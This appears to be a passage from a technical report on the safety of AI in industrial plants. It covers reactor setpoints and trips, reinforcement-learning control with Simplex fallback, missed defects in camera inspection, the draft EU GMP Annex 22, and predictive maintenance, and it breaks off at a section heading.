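Suppose the reactor runs at 170°C and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the variation follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 180°C trip is five standard deviations away, and about 3 readings in 10 million exceed it. An optimiser then raises the temperature to 176°C because the reaction yields more there. The trip is now two standard deviations away, and about 2.3% of readings exceed it.

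Each time the temperature reaches 180°C, the trip must act, which engineers call a demand. The frequency of accidents then follows from a short formula:

hazardous-event frequency = demand rate × probability that the protection fails on demand

If the trip fails on one demand in 100 and every such failure ends in a release, the expected frequency at 0.1 demands a year is 0.001 releases a year, or one in 1,000 years. At 2 demands a year, it is 0.02 releases a year, or one in 50 years. The risk rises although no component has broken, as with the housings that stuck in the mould.

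Converting readings into demands requires an assumption about how quickly the temperature varies. If each hour of the year counts as one independent reading, the figures are as follows.

| Setpoint | Chance that a reading exceeds 180°C | Demands a year | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170°C | 3 in 10 million | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 171.5°C | 1 in 90,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 173°C | 1 in 4,300 | 2 | 0.02 |
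| 176°C | 1 in 44 | 200 | Formula no longer applies |

On these assumptions, raising the setpoint from 171.5°C to 173°C makes a release 20 times as likely. Although a rise to 176°C looks worse, it is less likely to last, because the reactor would trip every other day and the operators would soon lower the setpoint. At 173°C the reactor would trip twice a year, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck.

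The formula suits protection that acts about once a year or less. At two demands a year it overstates the risk somewhat, because each successful trip also confirms that the device works. The bell curve is also approximate. At a setpoint of 170°C, a blocked cooling pipe would probably cause more demands than ordinary variation. But a higher setpoint makes such faults more dangerous too. If the cooling fails and the temperature climbs by one degree a minute, the operator has ten minutes before the trip when starting from 170°C, and seven when starting from 173°C.

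Control engineers reasonably reply that better control also reduces variation. If the model cut the standard deviation from 2 degrees to 0.8, a setpoint of 176°C would again be five standard deviations below the trip temperature, and the higher setpoint would be justified while the model worked. If the model failed and the old controller took over at 176°C, the variation would return and 2.3% of readings would exceed the trip temperature. A plant that relies on this argument must lower the setpoint whenever it switches the model off.

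### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program reads the state of the process, takes an action and receives a reward score. Training repeats this many times and adjusts the program towards actions that lead to a high total score. The trained program can set valves directly or send setpoints to existing controllers.

Trial and error on a live plant would include dangerous errors, so engineers usually train the program in a simulator or on the plant's past records. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives "thermal unsafety" as one reason for using a simulator. Either way, safety depends on a reward that covers every hazard and on a simulator or records that match the plant.

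**The reward.** *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The program reads two temperatures and sets a valve opening between 0 and 1. Its reward at each moment is

−(valve opening² + 1,000,000 × concentration error²) × time weight

The reward has no term for temperature, so an overheated reactor is not penalized unless the concentration is also wrong. With a steady feed, the right concentration largely fixes the temperature once the reactor has settled, so the omission matters more before then, when the temperature can overshoot. But the reward gives errors more weight as each run proceeds, and an error halfway through counts for only about 8% as much as the same error at the end. This is harmless in a simulation designed to study efficiency, but in a real reactor the same reward would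 leave out the main hazard and give little weight to the period when it is greatest.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes the hazard of overheating in the reward for a data centre's cooling units. The reward subtracts points for fan speed, cold-water use and air temperatures near or above a threshold. Before weighting, the temperature penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.7 at the threshold and 3 at three degrees above. But a program can still get a higher score by letting the air get slightly too warm if that saves enough fan energy. A limit that the process must never cross has to be enforced outside the reward.

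Lademann and colleagues analyse a program that learned in simulation to run the Darmstadt heating network. It chose when to use two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank. The engineers compared it with the existing rule-based control over 90 simulated days and then over three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
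|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (degrees) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller did better on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in reality. The size of the gap is uncertain because the trial lasted only three days and the real runs began from different conditions. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and over two days its totals were within 6% of the metered electricity and 5% of the metered gas. But a simulator can match total energy use and still get temperatures wrong. In this network the result was lukewarm water, but a similar error in a reactor's simulator could hide that the reactor was close to tripping.

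*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes using a learned model to control chiller plants, which make cold water for large buildings. The engineers had no accurate simulator and began with less than a year of records from each plant's rule-based controller, which had nearly always made the same choices in the same conditions. The model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load. It was accurate on past data, but its predictions hardly changed when the engineers varied the settings, so it was useless for choosing them.

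The engineers found this with tests based on known physics, such as the fact that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low. It had not shown up in ordinary accuracy scores. They then reduced the inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50 and trained the model on data from periods when the learned controller itself was running the plant. To make those data informative, the controller tried a promising but uncertain setting about 5% of the time. This experimentation is acceptable for chilled water within set limits. For a reactor that can overheat, someone would first have to show that every setting the controller might try is safe.

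In the same project, a thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F by the main thermometer. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, and it did save energy. But technicians sometimes recalibrate such sensors, which makes their readings jump. If someone corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the model had learned from new data.

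**Delay.** The chiller controller acts every five minutes and the Darmstadt controller every three. Lademann and colleagues note that nobody has analysed whether three minutes is fast enough. In the reactor example, where the temperature climbs one degree a minute, a controller that acts every five minutes could let it rise by half of the ten-degree margin between actions. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when they take an active part in control.

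### Results from working plants

The best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Engineers had not been able to automate this with conventional control. This account comes from the column's owner, formerly JSR and now ENEOS Materials, and from Yokogawa, which supplied the control system.

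According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies trained the program in a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then checked how it would have acted against past records, including periods when problems occurred, and later against live data. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, adds that operators spent six months reviewing the program's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The program then controlled the valves for 35 days from 17 January 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification.

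Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after about a year of testing. The companies report that it coped with seasonal swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, reportedly without problems caused by the model.

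The Yokkaichi deployment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can run part of a chemical plant for years, but weak evidence about rare accidents. The announcements omit how the companies matched the periods of manual and automatic control, and how many alarms and interlock activations occurred. Even if four years passed without a dangerous control failure, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75 a year at the 95% confidence level. Safety at Yokkaichi therefore has to rest on other layers, and ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS kept fixed limits on the program's outputs as well as the existing alarms and interlocks, and operators can switch the program off.

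Cooling systems have better published measurements. Luo and colleagues, who worked for DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested their learned controller for three months each at a university and a mixed commercial building, alternating it daily with Trane's rule-based controller. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% at the other, and it stayed within the operating limits about as often as the rule-based one. The developers ran the test themselves, but their method can be inspected.

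Google's earlier, better-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy at its data centres, is less well supported. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, though it counts the two Trane trials.

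Zhan and colleagues ran their controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator at first let it control only four of the eleven cooling units in a room, and later all of them. The controller used 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy than conventional control, and the researchers observed no temperature violations. Even with no violations in 2,000 hours, the true rate could still be about 13 a year. The company that provided the site helped fund the work and employs some of the co-authors. On a small test rig, where overheating was tolerable, two other learned controllers saved energy but exceeded the temperature limit.

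The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. The same is true of chemical plants, where suppliers are now giving AI more authority. In June 2026, Honeywell announced a control platform whose AI agents recommend or take action when a process starts to behave abnormally. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live demonstration at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, but gives no measured results. Plants also have less data for training or testing a model on abnormal situations than on any others.

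### Handing control to a conventional controller

CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and to have a fail-safe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control. The Simplex architecture is the most developed version of such a fail-safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple and safe controller on standby, and a monitor that switches control of the process between them.

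Run time assurance is attractive because engineers do not have to prove that the learned model is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the proof instead has to cover the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, which are much simpler. The backup controller continuously calculates a safe response, so one is ready whenever the monitor triggers a switch.

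*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common switching rule. Engineers define the recoverable states, from which the backup controller can always keep the process within its limits. This region is smaller than the set of safe states because processes take time to respond to control, as when a hot reactor cools slowly. Engineers then shrink the region by the furthest the process could move before the next check, and the monitor switches to the backup controller as soon as the process leaves the reduced region.

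For the reactor, suppose tests show that the conventional controller can always keep the temperature below 180°C if it takes over at 177°C or lower. The temperature can rise by at most one degree a minute, and the monitor checks it every 30 seconds. It can therefore rise by half a degree between checks, so the monitor must switch at 176.5°C. If the thermometer responds a minute late, the threshold falls to 175.5°C, and if it can also be wrong by a degree, to 174.5°C. The setpoint the optimiser would choose, 176°C, is above that threshold and so cannot be used.

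A monitor can also leave the learned controller in charge and reject or modify only the individual actions that would take the process out of the safe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this shielding. Shielding interrupts production less than switching controllers does, but it needs a reliable prediction of what each action will do.

All of this depends on the region being right, and temperature alone does not define it. A reactor at 172°C may be recoverable with little unreacted feed in it but not with a lot. If a soft sensor estimates the amount of feed, the monitor again depends on a learned model. The region also shrinks as deposits build up in the cooling jacket, so a boundary that engineers tested on a clean reactor may be wrong a year later. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a given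 situation was acceptable but struggled to list the rules in advance. The project ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and some combinations left the controller with no permitted action.

Some plants will also lack a backup controller proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. Its case studies involve groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, whose motion is easier to predict than a chemical reaction with an uncertain amount of feed.

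The monitor also needs accurate measurements of the process. If it shares a thermometer with the learned controller and that thermometer reads three degrees low, the monitor switches when the reactor is actually at 177.5°C, past the point of guaranteed recovery. If the trip uses the same thermometer, it will act late too. This is the same problem as the shared door switch on the moulding machine, and it has the same remedy, which is to use separate sensors for the controller, the monitor and the trip.

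A monitor that switches in time will also sometimes switch unnecessarily. Even at the original setpoint of 170°C, about one reading in 80 would exceed 174.5°C, and each would put the conventional controller in charge. Production staff would soon ask for a narrower margin. Some plants use no margin at all. At Darmstadt, the PLC restores rule-based control only after the storage temperature has left its permitted range, which is 45°C to 85°C in production. That is adequate for a heating network, where a brief excursion does little harm, but the reactor's monitor has to act before the temperature reaches the limit.

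Plants also need a rule for switching back to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch once the system is safe and stable, and the Darmstadt controller resumes automatically when the temperature returns to range. If a faulty sensor or a bad prediction caused the excursion, the learned controller may repeat it. In the chiller trials, a person at Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume, which gave the engineers a chance to find out what had gone wrong.

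## Quality inspection and missed defects

When a learned controller pushes a reactor past its operating limits, an alarm or automatic shutdown can still stop the process. A camera that inspects finished parts often has no such backup. If it accepts a cracked part, the crack may go unchecked until the part fails in use, and the factory's guards and interlocks do not protect the customer.

### From photographs to a reject decision

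The camera system that inspects plastic housings was trained on labelled photographs of good and cracked parts, but many plants have too few defective parts to train a system this way. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, a report on an industrial inspection competition, that engineers can hardly list every possible defect before production starts. Photographs of good parts are easier to collect and need no laborious labelling. Engineers therefore often train a model on good parts alone and have it flag anything unusual, which is called anomaly detection.

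*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. A large vision network, already trained on other images, turns each small patch of a photograph into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The system stores these lists for many good parts and discards near-duplicates. For each patch of a new part, it measures the distance to the most similar stored patch and uses that distance as the anomaly score. Clean metal should be close to a stored patch, while a crack should be far from all of them, even if nobody has photographed such a crack before. Other methods train a network to reconstruct the appearance of good parts and use the reconstruction error as the score.

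Roming and colleagues choose the rejection threshold by setting aside an eighth of the good photographs, finding the score that 95% of the values in them fall below, and multiplying that score by about 1.3 to 1.5. This method is practical because it requires no defective parts, but engineers can only use it to estimate how often the line will reject good parts. To measure recall, they need a collection of real defects, which many plants lack.

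### A missed crack in a brake part

Suppose a foundry casts brake calipers, which press the pads against the disc when the driver brakes. One casting cools unevenly and develops a fine crack in one corner. The crack appears as a faint line in the inspection photograph, the AI model's defect score falls just below the rejection threshold, and the caliper passes.

The carmaker's later checks have other purposes. An end-of-assembly test might apply the brakes a few times to look for leaks and measure braking force, and a caliper with a small crack would pass. Months of hard braking then lengthen the crack until the caliper leaks or breaks, and the driver loses some braking force.

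By that time the foundry has shipped many more calipers. A worn mould or a badly set furnace tends to produce the same defect repeatedly, and a model that misses one crack will probably miss others like it. Missed defects can therefore arrive in batches, even if the yearly average looks acceptable. The foundry can limit a recall to the affected batch only if it can match each caliper to its mould, date and photograph.

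The harm from a missed defect depends on the product. A metal particle in a battery cell can cause a short circuit and a fire, and a hairline crack in a vial can let bacteria into an injectable medicine.

### One million parts

Suppose the foundry makes one million calipers a year, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are defective. The model has a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 980 defective calipers and passes 20. It also rejects 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 9% of the 10,970 rejected calipers are defective.

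If recall falls to 90%, the number of defective calipers that pass rises from 20 to 100. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.999% to 98.991%, because good calipers outnumber defective ones by 999 to 1. A screen that rounds to one decimal place would show 99.0% in both cases. Nobody would notice the problem from the number of rejects either, since it falls by less than 1%, from 10,970 to 10,890.

### Pressure to cut false rejects

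Inspectors see false rejects every day, and these add up to 9,990 a year. If an inspector spends one minute on each rejected caliper, rechecking takes 183 hours a year. The 20 missed calipers cost the plant nothing until one of them fails. A production manager who asks for a higher threshold is therefore responding to the cost of rechecking, because it is the only cost the manager can see.

How much recall the plant loses depends on how well the scores separate good parts from defective ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average good part, and a recall of 98% puts it 2.05 below the average defective part, so the two averages are 4.38 standard deviations apart. To cut false alarms to 0.1%, the plant must raise the threshold to 3.09 standard deviations above the average good part.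 The threshold is then only 1.29 below the average defective part, and recall falls to 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Good calipers rejected | Recall | Defective calipers passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 98% | 20 | 98.999% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 99 | 99.890% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 75% | 254 | 99.965% |

Accuracy improves at each step, but more dangerous calipers reach the road. From the first row to the second, the plant saves about 9,000 minutes of rechecking but ships 79 more defective calipers, or roughly one for every two hours saved. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and the scores of faint defects may cluster just above those of good parts, so the actual number of missed defects could be higher or lower.

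The right threshold also depends on what happens to a product after inspection. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) contrasts a line where a second inspection can catch missed defects with one where accepted products leave immediately. The first line can reasonably concentrate on reducing false alarms, but the second should prioritize reducing missed defects. A plant that removes its second inspection to save money should therefore reconsider its threshold at the same time.

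### What factory studies found

In electronics plants, a machine measures the solder joints on each circuit board and flags suspect boards for a person to check. Nearly all flagged boards turn out to be good, so some plants want a machine-learning model to clear some of them. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested this idea for Siemens, using the machine's measurements rather than its images. They aimed to clear at least 40% of the false alarms while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

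Pfab and Rothering trained models on the first half of the records and tested them on a randomly chosen part of that half. Two models met both targets on average over ten training runs. They then ran these two models on the second half of the records, in five chronological slices, as if the plant had installed them. The models let through between 5% and 15% of the real defects, exceeding the 1% limit from the first slice onwards. They still cleared between 40% and 78% of the false alarms, so a plant that tracked only the hours saved would have considered the project a success.

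The failure came from splitting the data randomly into training and test sets, a common way of testing. The product data changed over time, and some patterns appeared only in certain periods. A random split puts examples from every period into both sets, so the test data resemble the training data more closely than future data do.

The failure would also have been hard to detect after installation. Once a model clears a board, no inspector looks at it, so the plant stops collecting the labels that would reveal a missed defect. Pfab and Rothering suggest inspecting a random sample of cleared boards. This can work in their setting, where about one flagged item in 100 is a real defect, but it works poorly at the foundry. An inspector checking 10,000 accepted calipers would find on average 0.2 defective ones at 98% recall and one at 90%, too few to tell the two recall rates apart. The foundry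 would learn more by regularly sending calipers with known cracks past the camera.

Bosch took a different approach to false rejects in a system it uses to inspect fuel injector needles in series production. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes how two cameras each photograph the needle from 18 angles as it turns. One model marks defects near the tip, where the needle seals, and another checks whether the shaft is bent.

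The engineers tested the system on 380 needles, of which 104 were defective. When any mark from either model was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. With ten fixed rules added, based on the existing quality standards for the part, it still caught all 104 and rejected 10.9% of the good ones. Under these rules, the system ignores very small marks, allows larger ones away from the sealing line, and rejects a needle with more than one small mark on that line. The engineers had finalized the rules and the models before the test.

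This is better than raising a threshold, because the rules state which flaws are acceptable and an engineer can check them against the drawing. The system missed none of the 104 defective needles, but its true miss rate could still be nearly 3% at the 95% confidence level. The model for the tip also found only 37% of the marked defects in single photographs, so the system relies on seeing each defect from several angles. The 18 views are not independent, since a scratch too faint for the model at one angle may be too faint at most of the others. The chance of missing a defect in all of them is therefore likely higher than the 1 in 4,000 that independence would imply.

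Human labels are another weakness in such tests. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), the system missed 6 of 96 defective sensors, mostly because the heat damage was very faint or the defect was near the edge. It also flagged several sensors that inspectors had labelled as good but that turned out to have real defects. If both the labellers and the model miss a defect, it counts as a correct acceptance, and the measured recall is too high.

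These models do seem well suited to some narrow tasks. *Topography scanning as a part of process monitoring in power cable insulation* (2026) reports that a two-network system found every defect in its test set without a false alarm. The Siemens models had also met their targets on test data, so the important result is how the system performs on cable made later.

Inspectors may also come to rely on the model. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot at an appliance factory in which the time for each check fell from 82 to 61 seconds and operators looked at the part 82% less often.

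The Siemens and Bosch studies count missed defects at the inspection station. They do not follow defective parts to customers, so they cannot show how often a missed defect leads to a recall or an injury.

### Benchmarks with changed lighting and faint defects

Researchers compare inspection models on public sets of photographs. For years the main one was MVTec AD, from the German software company MVTec, but the best methods now score so close to 100% on it that researchers can barely rank them. MVTec and its partners therefore released a harder set. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck et al., 2025) describes more than 8,000 photographs of eight kinds of product, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and extremely small defects. The training photographs show only good parts in ordinary lighting, while the test photographs include other lighting. MVTec keeps the answers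 to the main tests on its own server so that nobody can tune a model to them.

Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, ran INP-Former on both sets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. With default settings, INP-Former's AUROC was 99.7% on the old set and 63.4% on the new one. It was 52% for drinks cans and 46% for plastic wall plugs, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

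Changed lighting explains only a small part of this fall. Under ordinary lighting, the average on the new set was still 68%. Underexposed photographs lowered it by 4 points, and overexposed ones raised it by 1. These differences are rough because they come from one training run and 4 to 12 good photographs per product and lighting condition, but they suggest that the products and the faintness of the defects cause most of the difficulty.

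Other methods are much more sensitive to light. Heckler-Kram and colleagues report a competition that used a different measure, F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged pixels that are defective). The table compares two of the competition's baseline methods with its winner, ISVL, and with the newer SuperADD. The second column of scores is for the same scenes under a mix of familiar and unfamiliar lighting.

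| Method | F1, ordinary lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

The newer methods are more robust partly because engineers artificially vary the brightness of the training photographs. A plant that installed an older method a few years ago gets this benefit only if it replaces the model.

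Plants control their lighting better than these tests do, but lamps age and stray light gets in. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that such changes can cause false rejects, because good parts begin to look unusual. If staff respond by raising the rejection threshold instead of replacing the lamp, the system will miss real defects.

Small defects are a problem even on the old set. Liang and Osorio Rivera looked at how a method with an AUROC of 99.7% scored the 250 photographs with the smallest defects. At a plausible threshold, two standard deviations above the average score of the good photographs, the method missed about 36% of them. The analysis pools 15 kinds of product, so some of the effect may reflect harder products rather than smaller defects. A plant that cares about hairline cracks needs to know the method's recall on those cracks, not just its AUROC.

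The models in these tests train only on good parts, so in principle every defect is unfamiliar, but some kinds are much harder to detect than others. SuperADD reliably finds large additions, such as a piece of cloth lying on a fabric, but often misses thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. It also has trouble detecting missing parts or contents, such as the broken-off piece of a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. This is probably because the system compares patches, and each patch of an empty vial can look normal on its own.

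The scores overstate the danger in some respects. F1 measures how well a model outlines a defect, but a line can reject a part even if the model has marked only half of a scratch. MVTec also deliberately chose hard cases. A plant can add its own examples of defects, hold each part in a fixed position and use better lamps, as Bosch did with its rotating needle.

The new benchmark may be too hard, but other evidence suggests that the old one was also too easy. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) shows two recent models that locate defects very well in MVTec AD but fail on examples from real-world datasets. Outside the factory, *Kaputt* (2025) tested anomaly detectors and vision-language models on damaged retail goods, where items and their positions vary widely. None exceeded an AUROC of 57%. A vendor's score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the recall a buyer will get.

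### Draft EU rules for making medicines

Drug manufacturers are closer than most to having specific rules for such models. In the EU, they follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, have drafted an annex to it on AI. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers learned models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects vials based on camera images.

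Annex 22 is still a draft. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 19 October 2026, describes the annex as a proposal. Scilife, another vendor, says the EMA's inspectors aimed to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

For critical uses, the draft annex allows only models that stop learning before they enter service and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes language models and other generative AI from these uses. The ban on learning in service is stricter than the EU Machinery Regulation, which allows self-evolving models after independent assessment. The draft annex also requires thorough testing of frozen models.

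The exclusion of generative AI is the part most likely to change. GMP Publishing reports that many respondents opposed a ban on particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. EMA held a workshop about the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The outcome may matter little for the vial camera, because a conventional frozen image model already meets both conditions.

The test data must represent the full range of intended use, including rare variations, and cover each relevant subgroup, such as each type and severity of defect. The labels must be very accurate, which can be achieved, for example, by having several experts check them independently. The developers must not have had access to the test data, and the manufacturer must record when and how often anyone has used them. These rules apply even if a supplier trained the model.

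The draft also requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but doesn't specify an amount. This requirement is hard to meet for rare defects. To show a recall of at least 98% with 95% confidence, a model must catch all of about 149 defective samples, and the manufacturer needs that many for every subgroup it evaluates separately. If one vial in 1,000 is defective, the manufacturer would have to examine about 149,000 vials to find them. Artificial defects made by generative AI would be easier to obtain, but the draft discourages using them as test data.

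An expert in the process must set the pass mark before the acceptance test, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer therefore must know how many defects its human inspectors miss, which many plants may never have measured. The draft also suggests that a model with low confidence should report "undecided" instead of guessing, so that a person can inspect the vial.

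After installation, the manufacturer must watch for changes such as deteriorating lamps, and must consider a new test whenever the model, the process or the inspected product changes. Under such a rule, the foundry could not raise its threshold simply because rejects were accumulating.

The draft has two weaknesses. It lists accuracy as a suitable measure, although accuracy barely changed when the foundry's missed defects rose fivefold. It also lets a manufacturer get independent test data either by collecting new data after training or by setting aside part of a single pool before training. Pfab and Rothering used the second method and got a reassuring result that did not hold for later production. A manufacturer that wants to know how its model will perform next month should collect the test vials after training.

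## Predictive maintenance and missed failures

Unlike an inspection camera, a predictive maintenance model examines the machine that makes the product. In the reactor example, a pump moves the cooling water. If the pump's bearing seizes, the reactor loses its cooling even if the trip opens the cooling valve. The trip can still stop the feed, but the unreacted feed already in the tank keeps giving off heat as it reacts. A warning a month earlier would let the plant replace the bearing during a planned stop. If the model gives no warning and the plant, relying on the model, has stopped inspecting the pump, the fault may go unnoticed until the pump stops.

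### From vibration to a work order

A ball bearing has balls between an inner ring and an outer ring. When the outer ring cracks, each passing ball strikes the crack and sends a small shock through the housing. With eight balls and a shaft turning 25 times a second, this happens about 80 times a second. A vibration sensor on the housing records the shocks along with the noise of everything else nearby.

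Software cuts the recording into short windows and summarises each in a few numbers, such as the overall strength of the vibration, the height of its peaks and the strength of the 80-per-second pattern. Some models take the raw signal instead. Engineers may add the bearing's temperature, the load on the pump and the time since its last greasing. Service records supply the labels. If a technician replaced a failed bearing on 3 May, engineers mark the weeks before that date as "failing", and the model learns to tell them from ordinary weeks. In use, the model scores new recordings, and a score above the threshold triggers a warning.

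Other models estimate remaining useful life, which *SurvCF(t)* (2026) defines as the expected time to failure for a machine that has not failed yet. This is hard to predict because similar parts wear out at very different ages. In one bearing benchmark described in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (Le and Nguyen, 2026), the standard deviation of lifetimes was 47% of the average.

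That spread is also why plants want such models. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) distinguishes three maintenance strategies for trucks, and the same three apply to pumps. Reactive maintenance waits for a failure. Preventive maintenance follows a fixed schedule, which services some machines too early and others too late. Predictive maintenance schedules work when the data suggest a failure is approaching.

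Suppose the model estimates that the pump bearing has ten weeks left, with a standard deviation of three weeks, and the next planned shutdown is in six weeks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bearing has about a 9% chance of failing before the shutdown. A planner who sees only the ten-week estimate will wait, and even one who sees the 9% may do the same. If an extra stop now costs €10,000 and a breakdown costs €50,000, the expected cost of waiting is about €4,500. The policies in *Branching out* (2026) also weigh the cost of preventive replacement against the cost of replacement after a failure. Such calculations account for the danger of an overheated reactor only if someone includes it in the cost of a breakdown.

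A warning brings maintenance forward, but much of the saving from predictive maintenance comes from postponing or cancelling routine checks on machines that the model rates as healthy. A missed failure does the most harm when those checks have not been done.

### Rare failures and early repairs

Few plants let machines run until they break, so records that follow a machine until it fails are scarce. The bearing benchmark that Le and Nguyen describe has six bearings for training, and a well-known battery dataset has 124 cells. Companies rarely publish their own records, according to *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024). That paper introduced an exception, a dataset from the Swedish truck maker Scania.

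Prediction is difficult even with data from a large fleet. Dimidov and colleagues used the Scania data from 33,641 trucks to place an engine component in one of five stages of deterioration. With each stage weighted equally, individual models were right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This measure understates how useful the models are because it counts mistaking one stage for a neighbouring one as a complete error. The low score still shows that the available data are only weakly related to the stage of wear.

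In the competition that came with Scania's data, the penalty was 200 to 500 points for underestimating deterioration and 7 to 10 points for overestimating it. If the penalty is 500 points for missing a component in the last stage and 10 for a false alarm on a healthy one, a warning is worthwhile once the chance that a component is in the last stage exceeds about 2%. Penalties like these rightly push a model towards more warnings, but they cannot add failures that are missing from the records.

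Maintenance prevents many failures that would otherwise appear in a plant's records. If a plant replaces every bearing halfway through its life, it has no data on the second half. Statisticians call these records censored because they show that each bearing lasted until it was replaced, but not how much longer it would have lasted.

Le and Nguyen calculate how much information this loses. For bearings, they assume that damage grows with the cube of age, so most of the visible change comes near the end. The information in the sensor signal depends on the square of the speed at which damage grows, which here rises with the fourth power of age. Adding this up over the first part of the bearing's life gives

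share of information retained = (fraction of life observed)⁵

If a plant replaces bearings halfway through their life, the share is 1/32, so it would need at least 32 times as many bearings to learn as much about the state of wear. Replacing them at 80% of their life reduces the factor to about three. Predicting the date of failure is harder. The exponent becomes seven, which raises the factor for half a life to 128. These figures depend on the assumed damage curve. Early replacement loses far less information for equipment that shows most of its deterioration early.

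Censoring can also bias a model, though the bias does not always make the plant less safe. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains that if analysts use only the machines that failed, they leave out many long-lived ones that the plant replaced before they failed. The estimated lifetimes are too short, so the plant replaces machines too often. That wastes parts and exposes technicians to more maintenance work, but it does not leave worn machines running.

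A more dangerous bias arises because technicians choose which machines to repair. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) points out that failure-prone machines may have received more maintenance. Suppose technicians at the reactor plant have always changed the bearing on any pump that ran hot. In the records, hot pumps hardly ever fail, so a model trained on them may rate hot pumps as low-risk. Its predictions will be accurate as long as the technicians keep changing those bearings. If managers then tell them to wait for the model's warning, hot pumps will start to fail without one.

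### Unreliable labels

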